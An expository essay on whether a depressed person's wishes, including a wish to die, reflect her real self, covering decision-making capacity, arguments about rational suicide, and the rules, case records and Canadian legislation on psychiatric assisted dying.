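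Browne's explanation is that people feel authentic when they feel in control of their thoughts, emotions and behavior. A woman will welcome a drug if she thinks that depression has taken over and the drug weakens it, but not if she thinks that the drug has taken over. If this is right, a person who calls a state "the real me" is reporting that she feels in control in it, which doesn't show that her wishes in that state are wise or well informed. People can also feel in control when they are not, as the button-and-light experiments showed.

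Larger samples contain the same disagreement. Gibson, Cartwright and Read (2016), in *'In my life antidepressants have been…'*, asked 1,747 New Zealanders to complete that sentence. About 54% gave positive answers, 16% negative and 28% mixed. Some people who gave mixed answers were calmer but did not feel like themselves, including one who had always been considerate and became "the complete opposite" on medication. The percentages measure overall satisfaction, so they don't show how many people felt restored or altered.

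Studies of people who give up medication will find more who felt altered by it, because people who felt most like themselves on the drugs had less reason to stop. In *I want to live life, not just be in it!*, a study of people reducing or stopping psychiatric drugs, one man compared his medication to a cap that held down who he really was. *Toolkit to prompt and support stopping antidepressants in general practice* reports interviews with 31 patients, and the eight who had successfully stopped described feeling more like themselves.

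*Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (Thomson, Segrave and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with people both before and after treatment. Six patients, first diagnosed 18 years earlier on average, had electrodes implanted in their brains. Five gave a second interview nine to eleven months after the stimulation began. One man said he was again the person he had been 20 years before. His caregiver mostly agreed, but found him a little more self-centered than the man she remembered.

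Patients who benefited felt closer to who they had been before the illness but still far from who they wanted to be. Modeling them as they used to be would therefore not satisfy Yudkowsky's clause about the people we wished we were.

#### People with no earlier self to return to

After a long illness, even relatives may not remember what the person was like before it. One caregiver in Thomson and colleagues' study had forgotten who the real Fiona was. In *A reduced state of being*, a study of young adults with depression in Singapore, a 24-year-old woman said her friends wanted the old her back, but she could no longer remember what she used to be like.

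Other people may never have had a well period as adults. *Mislabeling Chronic Depression* describes a woman of 48 who had been low since adolescence, though she held a steady job and looked after an elderly parent. "I don't remember ever being happy," she told her doctors. She may have forgotten some happier times because of her low mood, but there was no clear well period to use as a model, so any account of what she would want if she were well would be a guess.

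A person can nevertheless come to regard a new state as her own. In his book *Listening to Prozac*, the psychiatrist Peter Kramer described Tess, who had suffered abuse as a child and later became depressed. She was astonished to be free from depression on Prozac. About eight months after she stopped taking it, she began to get worse and told Kramer, "I'm not myself." *Resolved and unresolved bioethical authenticity problems* uses her case to show a conflict between two intuitions: that we should believe what people say about their true selves, and that a drug cannot create a true self. A model of Tess based only on her life before Prozac would have missed the state she came to regard as her own.

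### Defending the depressed outlook

Some writers reject the assumption that their dark outlook is foreign to them. In *Rethinking Suicidality in the Context of Suicide-Affirmative Healthcare*, Merritt (2025) writes that she has had suicidal thoughts since her teens, although she has not been actively suicidal for many years. She calls these thoughts part of "the mosaic of my personhood". She complains that nearly all published accounts of such feelings come from people who have recovered and write in the past tense.

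She also explains why others may keep quiet. After she wrote openly about a crisis that followed the birth of her son, child protection officials investigated her family for 45 days, and for years she confided in few people. If others have also learned that speaking openly is risky, surveys and interviews will overstate support for the recovered view.

Merritt largely supports a proposal by the scholar Alexandre Baril, who wants health services to listen to suicidal people without judgment and stop using coercion. More radically, Baril would allow them assisted suicide with informed consent. Marsh and his coauthors reply that this would leave in place the social pressures that drive people to suicide. Merritt accepts that they may be right, and that nobody knows whether the approach would reduce deaths. A graver risk is that assisted suicide during a crisis would kill many people who would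 have gone on living, since most people who survive a suicidal crisis do not later die by suicide.

Merritt's history suggests a distinction between having a feeling and wanting others to act on it. During the crisis after her son's birth, she had psychosis and was certain that he would be happier without her. Her partner urged her to seek emergency care, and she now considers it fortunate that she agreed. She does not treat what she believed then as her real view. She identifies instead with a tendency that she has learned to live with, though she would prefer not to feel it all the time. She credits other people who understand such thoughts with saving her life. Respecting her account therefore means listening to her and helping her through bad periods, and gives no reason to treat a wish to die as an instruction.

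A different defense says that hopelessness is a reasonable response to the world. Fitzpatrick (2022), in *Ethics for the Depressed*, a philosopher who has struggled with depression himself, reconstructs the argument of a depressed friend called S:

1. If a person cannot achieve what she hopes for, hope is irrational for her.
2. Only a select few can achieve what they hope for, and for everyone else success is impossible.
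3. S is not one of the few.
4. So hope is irrational for S, and S should not hope.

Fitzpatrick doubts the second premise because it treats unlikely goals as impossible and all goals as alike. Accepting oneself may be hard in an unjust world, but it is easier than making the world just. He mainly objects that the conclusion needs a further premise, that nobody should hope when hope is irrational. Albert Camus's existentialist hero rejects this premise. He expects to fail but acts anyway because he values acting freely.

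Since S and the existentialist face the same world and respond differently, Fitzpatrick concludes that at least part of the cause must lie in S. He thinks depression compels S to make two leaps, from "unlikely" to "impossible" and from "impossible" to "don't try". S might then still want the same things as before, which would fit the finding that depressed people rate their goals as highly as others do.

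This shows that the facts alone do not force S to give up, but not that S is wrong to do so. The existentialist's defiance also comes from within him, yet people don't call it a symptom. The first leap is a better target for criticism, because S could check whether particular goals are out of reach. Fitzpatrick fears that S's pessimism about the world is accurate, but a person can be right about climate change and inequality and still underestimate what treatment could do for her.

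### Asking the same person twice

Few people fill in a long questionnaire at the worst point of an episode, so most of these answers probably come from people who were fairly well. The answers also rely on memory, which mood can alter. Depressed people may forget that they were ever happy, and people who have recovered may forget why their earlier view seemed convincing.

Zimmermann, Nunes and Fleck (2018), in *How do depressed patients evaluate their quality of life?*, avoided some of these problems in a very small study. They asked six women in Brazil to think aloud while answering a questionnaire, first during a depressive episode and again six months later, after they had recovered. One woman rated her quality of life as good both times, so her ratings alone would have shown no change, but her explanations differed. While depressed, she said that she ate well and had opportunities to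 go out, even though she didn't want to. After recovering, she said that she had stopped worrying about her children.

The women did not judge everything better when well. Before treatment, four of the six said they badly needed medical help. After recovering, two said they did not need it at all and four said they needed it "more or less", although all six were still taking antidepressants and seeing a doctor every two weeks. Some did not count this as medical treatment. Others may have underestimated what had helped them, and a recovered patient who makes this mistake could stop treatment too soon.

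A better study would ask the same people, both when depressed and when well, which state's wishes others should follow if the two conflict. It would also ask them for their reasons and have them predict what they would say in the other state. Some participants should answer first while well, so that researchers could separate the effect of mood from the effect of having answered before. The study would also need to include people with lifelong depression and people who distrust psychiatry. It would have to promise them that honest answers would not prompt a visit from officials, but still make sure that anyone in danger got help.

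Suppose 100 people took part, and 60 chose their well self both times, 15 chose their depressed self both times, and 25 chose whichever self they were when asked. The well self would get 85% support if they were surveyed when well and 60% if they were surveyed when depressed. Someone who followed the well view of the first 60 would have their agreement in both states. For the 25 who switch, counting answers cannot show which self speaks for them. Researchers could still test whether the switch depends on a belief they can check, such as the belief that treatment will never work, and whether correcting it changes the answer.

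## Arguments over whether suicide in depression can be rational

Suicidal crises often pass, and crisis lines and doctors can help people get through them. Philosophers disagree about whether a depressed person's wish to die could ever be rational. The dispute bears on Mara's statement that she would rather not exist. Calling such a wish rational would mean only that it rests on sound reasoning from true beliefs, not that anyone should act on it.

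### Comparing possible futures

The philosopher Richard Brandt, in *The Morality and Rationality of Suicide* (1975), described suicide as a choice between "world-courses", or ways the future could go. The person dies soon in one of them and later in the others. He held that the rational choice is the one she would make "under conditions of optimal use of information", taking all her desires into account (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Baccarini (2011), in *Utilitarizam, unutarnja perspektiva i pitanje samoubojstva*, adds that she must compare an early death with the best of the futures in which she lives, which may be very different from the one she expects.

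On Brandt's account, a person considering suicide compares a shorter life with a longer one, so she does not have to compare being alive with being dead. This answers some philosophers' old objection that nobody can rationally choose death, because nobody knows what being dead is like or because a dead person has no future that the choice could improve.

Depression distorts the comparison between dying and living on. A person who thinks only about how bad things are may never consider the best future open to her. She also misjudges how likely things are. A man whose partner has left him assumes that everyone else will reject him too, partly because in his low mood he forgets the people who once liked him. Depression also makes a trip or an evening with friends unappealing to imagine, so a depressed person gives it almost no weight, even if she would enjoy it once her mood had lifted. Brandt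 concluded that decisions to die made in depression are generally irrational, because death is irreversible and the mood is temporary.

One of his examples is a successful manager whose business fails and who then loses his wife, money and friends. The manager sees only what he has lost. To choose rationally, he would have to consider that he could find another job (even selling shoes could be enjoyable), a new relationship, and friends who would not desert him in a crisis.

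Brandt was arguing partly against David Hume, who believed that people fear death too much to throw away a life worth keeping. Hume thought that choosing to die was nearly enough to show that a person had good reason to. The follow-up studies count against Hume, because most people who survived a suicidal crisis did not later die by suicide. Brandt also thought Hume was too used to comfort to see that a life he would have called shameful and poor could be quite acceptable to the person living it.

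### When the prospects really are bad

The manager's prospects were better than he thought. Daniel, a hypothetical 61-year-old who has been depressed for four years, is a harder case for the theory. Two antidepressants have failed, a back injury has ended his working life, and he lives alone. None of these facts is a distortion caused by his depression. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is hard to call a depressed person's sense of isolation irrational when she is in fact isolated.

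On Brandt's account, depression alone does not make Daniel's wish to die irrational, but he has to consider the best future available to him, which is unlikely to be a repeat of the past four years. If the remission rates from the third and fourth steps of the STAR*D study applied to him, two more treatments would give him about a 25% chance of remission. A depressed person can easily hear that figure as "no chance". Better pain treatment, company or help with money could also improve his life even if the depression did not fully lift. He would then have to judge that future by how he would find it while living it, which is hard in a mood in which nothing appeals to him.

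He might also be wrong about whether things will improve. If he waits and they don't, he spends longer in misery, which is a serious harm, but if he dies when they would have improved, the mistake can't be undone. Someone who is unsure of his own estimates therefore has a strong reason to wait and let other people help him check them.

The theory has a gap here because it requires a comparison that a person in Daniel's state cannot reliably make. Others can give him the facts and the odds, but they can't tell him how many bad months a good year is worth. Under the theory, that depends on his own desires, some of which the depression may have weakened or produced. Brandt later published a wider theory of rational desire that addresses this. When he wrote that suicide could be rational, he had clearer cases in mind, such as terminal illness, though he pointed out that few terminally ill people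 take their own lives. He thought that many people who kill themselves after losing status or wealth are being shortsighted.

Cholbi (2022), in *The Rationality of Suicide and the Meaningfulness of Life*, argues that well-being may not be all that matters. A person might expect a tolerable future and still see no point in putting effort into it. This fits many depressed people, since loss of interest is one of the two core symptoms of depression. But Cholbi also observes that most people's sense of meaning rises and falls over their lifetime. Daniel's current view that nothing has a point is therefore weak evidence that he will think so in two years.

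### The test of decision-making capacity

Doctors and courts mostly do not try to decide whether a patient's choice is rational. They ask whether she has decision-making capacity. If she does, they must normally respect her decision about treatment, however unwise it seems, and if she doesn't, somebody else decides. In England and Wales, as Gough (2025) explains in *Affect, Autonomy, Authenticity, and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, a person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use it in deciding and communicate the decision. Many doctors and researchers use a slightly different list. Suppose that Mara refuses an antidepressant:

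- **Understanding:** she can explain in her own words what the drug does and what may happen without it.
- **Appreciation:** she accepts that she is ill and that the information applies to her.
- **Reasoning:** she can compare taking the drug with refusing it by their likely consequences.
- **Expressing a choice:** she gives a clear answer and does not keep reversing it.

Appreciation, the second ability, causes most of the difficulty in depression. Mara might correctly repeat that more than a third of patients reach remission on their first drug and then add, "But it won't work for me." On a narrow reading of appreciation, she passes if she agrees that she has depression and that the drug could in principle help someone like her. On a wider reading, she must also be able to take seriously a future in which she gets better. The philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe has argued that severe depression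 can remove this ability because it changes which possibilities a person can experience as real. Mara could then know the odds without experiencing recovery as a real possibility for herself. Owen, Freyenhagen, Hotopf and Martin reached a related conclusion in 2015 from interviews with depressed patients. They found that patients with severe depression, unlike those with milder depression, tended to lose some of the abilities to think about the future that treatment decisions require.

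The wider reading explains why a patient can answer every factual question and still worry her doctor. But it could also turn the test into a rule that depressed patients must agree with their doctors. Optimists and pessimists often judge odds differently, and as Gough points out, we do not usually think either group is unable to decide. A patient who has tried six treatments would also have grounds for saying "It won't work for me".

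An assessor therefore has to ask for the reasons behind what a patient says. He could ask her what her life would be like if a treatment worked, what a first sign of improvement would be, and what she would tell a friend with the same medical history. If she can describe that life in detail and explain from her own history why she thinks it unlikely, she has grasped that improvement is possible, even if she underestimates the odds. If she can only repeat that improvement is impossible, she probably has not. The answers can mislead, though, because an exhausted patient may be too slowed down to imagine anything on request, and an articulate one may describe a happy future without believing in it.

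#### How often depressed patients have capacity

Most depressed patients do well on the standard tests of decision-making capacity. In the MacArthur Treatment Competence Study, published in 1995, Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum tested people in hospital with depression, schizophrenia or heart disease. About a quarter of the depressed patients scored in the impaired range for understanding, appreciation or reasoning, compared with about half of those with schizophrenia and about one in eight of those with heart disease. The cutoffs were statistical, so a low score did not mean that a court would have found the patient incapable.

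Estimates also depend on who judges. In 2003 Vollmann and colleagues used a similar test with 35 depressed patients and classed 20% of them as impaired, whereas the patients' own doctors thought only about 3% lacked capacity. Either the test was too strict or the doctors missed problems that a structured interview reveals. A study of 200 psychiatric inpatients by Owen and colleagues (2009) found that psychosis and mania were most strongly linked to incapacity. Among patients without psychosis, those with more depressed mood were more likely to lack capacity.

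These figures are a good reason not to treat every depressed patient as incapable, but they are much weaker evidence about suicidal wishes. The patients were deciding about treatment, and capacity can differ from one decision to the next. Someone may be able to choose between two antidepressants and still be unable to think clearly about whether to go on living. The figures also exclude patients who were too ill or too withdrawn to take part. The tests mostly measure appreciation in the narrow sense, so if the wider reading is correct, the figures overstate how many depressed patients have capacity.

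Many philosophers accept that in an emergency, when there is no time for a careful assessment, others may intervene first and assess later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as erring on the side of life. Temporarily restricting the liberty of someone who was thinking clearly is a less serious mistake than letting someone who was confused die. This reasoning supports short interventions better than long ones. Callaghan, Ryan and Kerridge (2013), in *Risk of suicide is insufficient warrant for coercive treatment for mental illness*, argue that the risk alone does not justify forced treatment. Both positions can be right, since keeping someone safe overnight is very different from medicating her against her will for months.

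### The charge of discrimination

If many depressed patients have capacity, someone who denies that any of them could rationally want to die needs a reason other than incapacity. Hewitt (2013), in *Why are people with mental illness excluded from the rational suicide debate?*, suspects that the usual reasons are prejudices. She challenges the assumptions that psychological pain is less real than physical pain and that mental illness always makes a wish to die irrational. If both are false, she argues, people with serious mental illness should not be ruled out by definition.

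Schuklenk and van de Vathorst (2015), in *Treatment-resistant major depressive disorder and assisted dying*, apply similar reasoning to the law. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some jurisdictions allow assisted dying for competent people whose chronic illness makes life permanently not worth living to them.
2. Some people with treatment-resistant depression are competent and regard their lives in the same way.
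3. Treating the two groups differently would require a relevant difference between them, and there is none.
4. So excluding people with treatment-resistant depression is unfair discrimination.

The demand for equal treatment is a problem only for people who accept assisted dying for other illnesses. The National Elf Service, a website that summarizes mental health research, points out that the paper is addressed to them. Someone who opposes all assisted dying could accept the demand and meet it by refusing everyone.

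The third step is the most questionable, and the most likely relevant difference is permanence. "Treatment-resistant" usually means that two antidepressants have failed, as they have for Daniel, and he may still have about a one-in-four chance of remission with the next two. Doctors are poor at predicting which depressed patients will recover. Schuklenk and van de Vathorst could answer that the course of some physical illnesses is also uncertain and that a law could require more failed treatments. That is a fair reply, but it replaces a principle about equality with a practical question about how certain a prognosis must be, and the answer could leave very few depressed people eligible.

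People also disagree about what to do when it is unclear whether a depressed person who requests assisted death has the capacity to decide. Defenders of access presume that adults can make their own decisions, so they want clear evidence of incapacity before anyone refuses the request, while critics want clear evidence of capacity before anyone grants it. The presumption works well for ordinary medical choices, because a patient who has second thoughts can usually change course. It is less convincing for an irreversible decision made by someone whose illness often includes thoughts of death.

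### The wish to die as a symptom

Many psychiatrists would say that a depressed person's wish to die is part of the illness. A person with a fever may feel cold and ask for blankets in a warm room. The fever makes her feel cold whatever the temperature, so her feeling is no guide to how warm the room is. If depression similarly produces a wish to die whatever a person's life is like, her wish is no guide to whether her life is worth living. Many suicidal people fit this account. Their impulse comes and goes, and they are often ambivalent, hoping that somebody will intervene.

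Some studies have found that over 90% of suicidal people had symptoms of depression before they died, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But most people with depression never attempt suicide, so the illness alone does not explain the wish to die. People without depression can have it too. *Rational Suicide, Euthanasia, and the Very Old* reports that between 2% and 6% of older people living in the community have recently wished to die, and that only a minority of them have major depression.

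The diagnostic manual cannot settle the matter either. It lists recurrent thoughts of death as a symptom, so a psychiatrist who cites the list as proof that the wish is disordered is repeating a judgment made when the list was drawn up. Fatigue is also on the list, and a depressed person who says she is tired is right. To show that Mara's wish works like the shivering, a psychiatrist would need evidence that it does not respond to her circumstances, for example that it stays the same when her family reassures her and when her work goes well, but disappears within weeks of effective treatment.

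Zürcher (2022), in *Free will and the desire for suicide in mental illness*, objects to the distinction that Swiss and German courts have drawn between wishes that express a mental illness and wishes that a person has formed for herself. In his view, the cause of a wish does not matter. He relies on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account, in which people have free will when they have the desires they want to have. A mother's love for her children is her own, even though she did not choose it and biology had a lot to do with it. Zürcher holds that a wish to die could likewise be a person's own, even if an illness caused it, provided that it expresses what she fundamentally cares about.

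He is right that a wish can have a cause and still be a person's own. By his own standard, though, many suicidal wishes would not count as the person's own, because many people who have them want to be rid of them. The standard also works poorly for people who change their minds about which wishes are theirs. Whenever she fell ill, the woman in the British survey took her suicidal thoughts for her true desires, so they might have passed Frankfurt's test, yet when well she wanted doctors to overrule her. A person's approval of a wish during an episode may itself be a product of the illness.

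### Feelings that rule a decision

Gough tries to explain what goes wrong in such cases without relying on the cause of the wish or on whether the choice is a bad one. His main example is anorexia. A young woman may freely decide to lose some weight, and the desire may then grow until she gives up any other wish that conflicts with it. In extreme cases this includes the wish to live, and she says that she does not mind dying. By then her desires no longer conflict and she endorses them on reflection, so she counts as autonomous under theories that judge autonomy by inner harmony. Gough thinks that the harmony is itself a sign of the damage, and he calls this the problem of tyrannical coherence.

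He describes three features that give a feeling this kind of power. It may be fixed, meaning that it does not respond to the person's other beliefs and desires. It may drive her actions so strongly that resisting is exhausting. It may also reshape her other thoughts so that they support it. He writes that anyone who has given up smoking knows this last feature, because the craving seems like one's own sensible view that a single cigarette can't hurt. A fixed feeling with either of the other two features is enough to undermine a decision. A sudden urge can do so without being fixed, if the person acts on it before she has had a chance to reject it. Gough applies this to depression with the case of a patient who refuses treatment under an intrusive urge to die. He argues that her refusal should not carry legal weight, because she might well have rejected the urge given time.

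He proposes a condition he calls non-tyranny: a person decides autonomously only if she can resist the influence of any given feeling on the decision. This would fill a gap in the capacity test. Mara might understand the odds of recovery, believe them, apply them to herself and reason well about them, and still be unable to reach any conclusion except the one her hopelessness leads her to. Something would clearly be wrong with how she was deciding, even though her beliefs were sound.

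The condition is hard to apply. Gough distinguishes between being unable to resist a feeling, which undermines a decision, and refusing to resist it, which does not. As a vegan, for example, he has no intention of eating meat, but he could if he chose to. An assessor can learn that a depressed patient will not change her mind, but has no test to show whether she could. If she recovered and her wish to die vanished along with her hopelessness, this would show that the wish depended on the feeling, but not that she had been unable to resist it. Taken literally, the condition may also count too many decisions as lacking autonomy. It seems to imply that a father who could not bring himself to abandon his child, whatever the arguments for doing so, lacks autonomy in that decision, and few people would accept this.

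Still, the condition suggests something a doctor can look for. If a patient can spend even part of an afternoon considering what she would do if she stayed alive, hopelessness is not the only influence on her decision. If everything she considers leads her to the same conclusion, and she gives up each earlier attachment as soon as it becomes a reason to live, the doctor has good reason to doubt that the decision is her own.

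### Worthlessness

The arguments so far mostly concern a person who expects a bad future. Many suicidal people are troubled at least as much by what they think of themselves. In *The Type of Feelings of Worthlessness That Poses a High Risk* (2025), Danica Janse van Vuuren reviews research in which feelings of worthlessness are among the strongest risk factors for suicidal thoughts in depression. This may be partly because people with more severe depression tend to have more of both. But feeling worthless can also give a person a motive for suicide that pessimism does not. A person who believes she does not deserve to live may be unmoved by hearing that her future will be good, because she thinks she does not deserve that either.

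Psychiatrists have usually graded feelings of worthlessness by strength, from disappointment in oneself to self-hatred. Janse van Vuuren proposes that they also differ in kind. Reactive worthlessness is a response to something in particular, as when a mother feels like a failure around her grown children because of things she could not have prevented. Pervasive worthlessness affects how a person experiences everything, including other people, their own body and what they feel able to do. Janse van Vuuren argues that only the pervasive kind puts someone at immediate high risk. This hypothesis is drawn from memoirs, surveys and clinical descriptions, and researchers have not yet tested it. Until they do, reactive worthlessness is no reason to assume that someone is safe, especially as current suicide risk assessments are poor at identifying who is in danger.

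If a person wishes to die because she believes she is worthless, she is condemning herself, not judging that a shorter life would be better for her than a longer one. She has not made the comparison that Brandt, the best-known defender of rational suicide, requires, so her wish does not meet his standard.

Worthlessness can also look like concern for others. When Mara calls herself a burden, she partly means that she needs a lot of help and that her family is tired, which may be true. But needing help does not make her worthless, and a tired family may still be horrified at the thought of losing her. If she believes she is not worth helping, a friend who argues with her about how much help she needs will not address that belief. It calls for an urgent response, beginning with a direct question about whether she is thinking of suicide.

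### What research on depressive realism can add

The button-and-light experiments do not support a hopeless person's belief that nothing will improve, though she might defend it by citing depressive realism, the claim that depressed people see more clearly than others. A habit of answering "none" when asked how much control she has gives the right answer when a button is useless, but it will mislead her about her future whenever something she does could help.

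Studies of forecasts are more relevant, and they mostly support Brandt. People with severe symptoms expected fewer good events than they went on to experience. Students with more depressive symptoms also expected less joy from reaching their goals, which fits the idea that future goods become less attractive. But the forecasts covered only the next 30 days, so we cannot infer from them how well depressed people foresee the next ten years. Their predictions of bad events were also not consistently too gloomy.

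The failures to replicate depressive realism show that depression does not generally improve judgment, but they do not justify dismissing everything a depressed person believes. Averaged over all kinds of task, the difference in accuracy is tiny. Depressed people were slightly more accurate than others in the 2012 meta-analysis and slightly less accurate in the larger one from 2026. Daniel may be entirely right about his back, his income and how often his phone rings, and a doctor who dismissed these beliefs as symptoms would deserve to lose his trust. But his certainty that no treatment will ever help him is a forecast about good things happening, and severely depressed people tend to be too pessimistic in such forecasts. The doctor can tell him so while taking the rest of his account seriously.

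## Psychiatric assisted dying in case records and law

Daniel's doctor can disagree with him about his prospects and keep treating him. In a country that allows assisted dying for psychiatric suffering, Daniel could also ask for help to die, and doctors would have to decide whether to grant his request. Belgium and the Netherlands have allowed this for more than twenty years. Canada planned to allow it from March 17, 2027, but its government now wants to keep it illegal.

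### The Dutch and Belgian rules

In 1994 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in the case of Boudewijn Chabot, a psychiatrist who had helped a physically healthy woman of 50 to die after she lost both her sons. The court accepted that suffering without a physical cause could in principle justify assisted death. It still convicted Chabot because no independent doctor had examined her, but it did not punish him.

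Under a law in force since 2002, a Dutch doctor must be satisfied that a patient's request for assisted dying is voluntary and well considered, and that the suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement. Doctor and patient must also conclude together that there is no reasonable alternative. A second, independent doctor must see the patient. In psychiatric cases, the committees that review these deaths also expect an independent psychiatrist's opinion.

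Belgium's law, also from 2002, requires a repeated request from a competent patient whose constant and unbearable suffering comes from a serious, incurable disorder and cannot be relieved. If the patient is not expected to die soon, two other doctors must give an opinion, one of them a psychiatrist or a specialist in the disorder, and the doctor must wait at least a month after the written request. In both countries, the official review takes place after the patient has died.

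Psychiatric cases are a small share of assisted deaths, but in the Netherlands their number has risen quickly. *Medical Assistance in Dying and Mental Disorder* (2026), a report to the Canadian Parliament by the Special Joint Committee on Medical Assistance in Dying, cites official Dutch counts of 138 in 2023 and 219 in 2024, about 2% of all cases. Thirty of the 219 people were between 18 and 30. Belgium's commission counted 48 psychiatric cases among 3,423 assisted deaths in 2023. These figures cover all psychiatric disorders, not only depression.

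They also leave out requests that did not end in an assisted death, which among young people far outnumber those that did. Schweren and colleagues (2025) examined 397 Dutch applications from people under 24. Applicants withdrew 47% of them and doctors rejected 45%. About 3% ended in assisted death, and in about 4% the applicant died by suicide during the process.

### Sixty-six Dutch deaths

Dutch review committees publish summaries of some of their cases. Scott Kim, Raymond De Vries and John Peteet (2016) analyzed the summaries of 66 psychiatric cases from 2011 to 2014. Of the patients, 70% were women and about a third were 70 or older. Depression was the main problem in 36 cases (55%). Most patients had been ill for years and had attempted suicide or spent time in psychiatric hospitals. Most also had personality disorders, and the summaries described most as isolated or lonely.

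More than half of the patients had refused at least one treatment, most often because they lacked motivation. Someone who has already had a dozen treatments can reasonably decline another. But loss of motivation is also typical of depression, so a doctor who agrees that no reasonable alternative remains may be relying on a patient's judgment that the illness has shaped.

The doctors involved disagreed in 16 of the 66 cases (24%), for instance over whether the patient was competent or whether a treatment was still worth trying. Seven cases had no independent psychiatric input. In 18 cases the doctor who carried out the request was new to the patient, and 14 of these doctors came from a mobile clinic that takes on requests other doctors have declined. The review committees found that the rules had been broken in one case.

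Disagreement shows that competent doctors can apply the same criteria to the same patient and reach different answers, but not that any particular decision was wrong. A patient who is refused can look for another doctor.

The committees drew their summaries largely from reports by the doctors who had carried out the requests. Those doctors had to show that they had followed the law, so they had little reason to dwell on their own doubts. In a second analysis of the same summaries, Doernberg, Peteet and Kim found that 36 of the 66 contained only an overall judgment of the patient's capacity, with no record of which abilities the doctor had assessed. A reader can't tell whether these doctors tested the abilities carefully but didn't record it, or didn't test them. The summaries also omit everyone whose request failed, so readers can't use them to compare the patients who died with those whom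 doctors turned away.

### One hundred Belgian requests

A Belgian study followed requests from the start, including those that did not end in death. Lieve Thienpont and colleagues (2015) reviewed the files of 100 consecutive psychiatric patients who asked for euthanasia between 2007 and 2011. Seventy-seven were women, and the average age was 47. Fifty-eight had depression and 50 had a personality disorder, with some having both. By the end of 2012, the requests had turned out as follows:

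| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Granted and carried out | 35 |
| Granted, but the patient postponed or canceled because having the option was enough | 8 |
| Granted, but the patient withdrew because the family objected | 2 |
| Granted, but the patient was in prison | 1 |
| Granted, but the patient died by suicide first | 2 |
| Withdrawn before a decision | 38 |
| Still undecided | 8 |
| Patient died before a decision (four by suicide) | 6 |

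Belgian law requires doctors to accept that nothing can relieve a patient's suffering. They had accepted this for the eight patients in the second row, yet permission to die seems to have relieved their suffering enough for them to go on living. Supporters of access can argue that a ban would deny patients this relief. Opponents can answer that the doctors were wrong about at least eight of 48 patients, and that nobody can know how many of the 35 who died might also have found a way to live.

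Both arguments go a little beyond the evidence. Thienpont and colleagues had no comparison group, so the eight might have felt better without permission, perhaps because somebody had taken their suffering seriously. Some had only postponed the procedure and could have gone through with it after the study ended. Thienpont had also assessed the patients herself, so she helped to report on requests she had judged. An independent interviewer might have heard other reasons for withdrawing.

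### Canada's planned opening and its reversal

Canada legalized medical assistance in dying, or MAID, in 2016 for people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable. In 2021, after a Quebec court ruling, Parliament extended it to people who were not close to death. Parliament excluded those whose only condition was a mental illness, but set a date for the exclusion to end. It has since postponed that date twice, most recently to March 17, 2027.

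A joint parliamentary committee reviewed the question again in 2026. It heard 44 witnesses and in June recommended that the exclusion continue indefinitely. An earlier version of the committee had supported access in principle in 2023, and a Bloc Québécois member called the new position a 180-degree turn.

Senators Rosemary Moodie, Pamela Wallin and Kristopher Wells dissented, objecting that more than two-thirds of the witnesses had already publicly opposed the change, and that the committee had not invited the Canadian Psychiatric Association, which had just published guidance for assessors. They and the Bloc wanted the government to ask the Supreme Court whether the exclusion is constitutional. Senator Pierre Dalphond replied that the soundness of the evidence matters more than the number of witnesses on each side. That is true, but the committee could not weigh evidence from people it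 had not invited. Dalphond supported the recommendation only as a pause. He considers a permanent ban unconstitutional and wants an independent body to review every psychiatric approval before the patient dies.

On October 7 the justice minister, Sean Fraser, announced that the government would follow the recommendation. He cited poor access to mental health care in some communities and the lack of consensus on when a mental illness is irremediable (Van Dyk, 2026, *Liberals to exclude people who solely suffer from mental illness from MAID*). On October 27 he introduced the resulting bill, C-41. It removes the exclusion's end date, so the exclusion would last until a future Parliament changed the law (Aiello, 2026, *Liberals table bill restricting access to MAID for mental illness*).

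According to Horizon's *Assisted-dying legislation advances in Parliament amid controversy over safeguards* (2026), the House of Commons approved the bill at second reading on November 17 by 225 votes to 89, and it then went to the justice committee. The Canadian Press' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026) reports that nearly 40 Conservatives voted for the bill. It still needed a final vote in the Commons and Senate approval. If Parliament does not change the law by March 17, the exclusion will end as planned.

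The courts could also end the exclusion of psychiatric MAID. Claire Elyse Brosseau, who says she has been in treatment for 35 years, has been challenging it in an Ontario court since 2024. Her side relies partly on the discrimination argument that Schuklenk and van de Vathorst made. Justice officials told the joint committee that Parliament could permit or prohibit psychiatric MAID without violating the constitution.

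### Irremediability as a legal test

To qualify for MAID, a person must have a "grievous and irremediable medical condition". The Special Joint Committee on Medical Assistance in Dying sets out what this means in law:

- The person has a serious and incurable illness, disease or disability.
- She is in an advanced state of irreversible decline in capability.
- Her suffering is lasting and intolerable to her, and nothing can relieve it under conditions she considers acceptable.

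The last condition gives the patient more say than Dutch law does. Jim van Os, a Dutch psychiatrist who opposes the expansion, told the committee that a Canadian doctor cannot insist that a patient first try something else. Mona Gupta, a Canadian psychiatrist who supports it, replied in effect that refusing treatment does not make anyone eligible, because the illness must still be incurable. Under the Canadian Psychiatric Association's guidance, assessors should examine which treatments a patient has tried, for how long and with what result, and ask why she has not tried others. The guidance also excludes anyone who suffers mainly because of social factors such as poor housing.

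Critics such as the psychiatrist Sanjeev Sockalingam answered that this describes how to carry out an assessment but gives no evidence-based criteria for its result. No blood test or scan shows that a depression will never lift. The psychiatrist Karin Neufeld described a man who, in her view, would have met the criteria for assisted dying but later regained the will to live. Her example shows that such an assessment can be wrong, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

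The two sides also disagree about how sure a doctor has to be that a patient's depression is irremediable. Suppose doctors judge 100 patients' depression irremediable, and 90 would have stayed ill while 10 would have recovered. A supporter can say that demanding certainty leaves 90 people to suffer for the sake of 10. An opponent can say that the law permits these deaths only when the condition is irremediable, and in 10 cases it was not. Supporters add that doctors can't be certain about some physical illnesses either. Marcus Powlowski, a doctor and the committee's Liberal co-chair, concludes instead that MAID may be inappropriate in those cases too.

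Nobody knows the real figure, and it can't be calculated from records of assisted deaths, because the patients died before anyone could find out whether the doctors were right. A better study would ask psychiatrists to predict which patients in ordinary treatment will never recover, and then follow those patients for years. Psychiatrists' predictions should be tested this way before a law relies on them.

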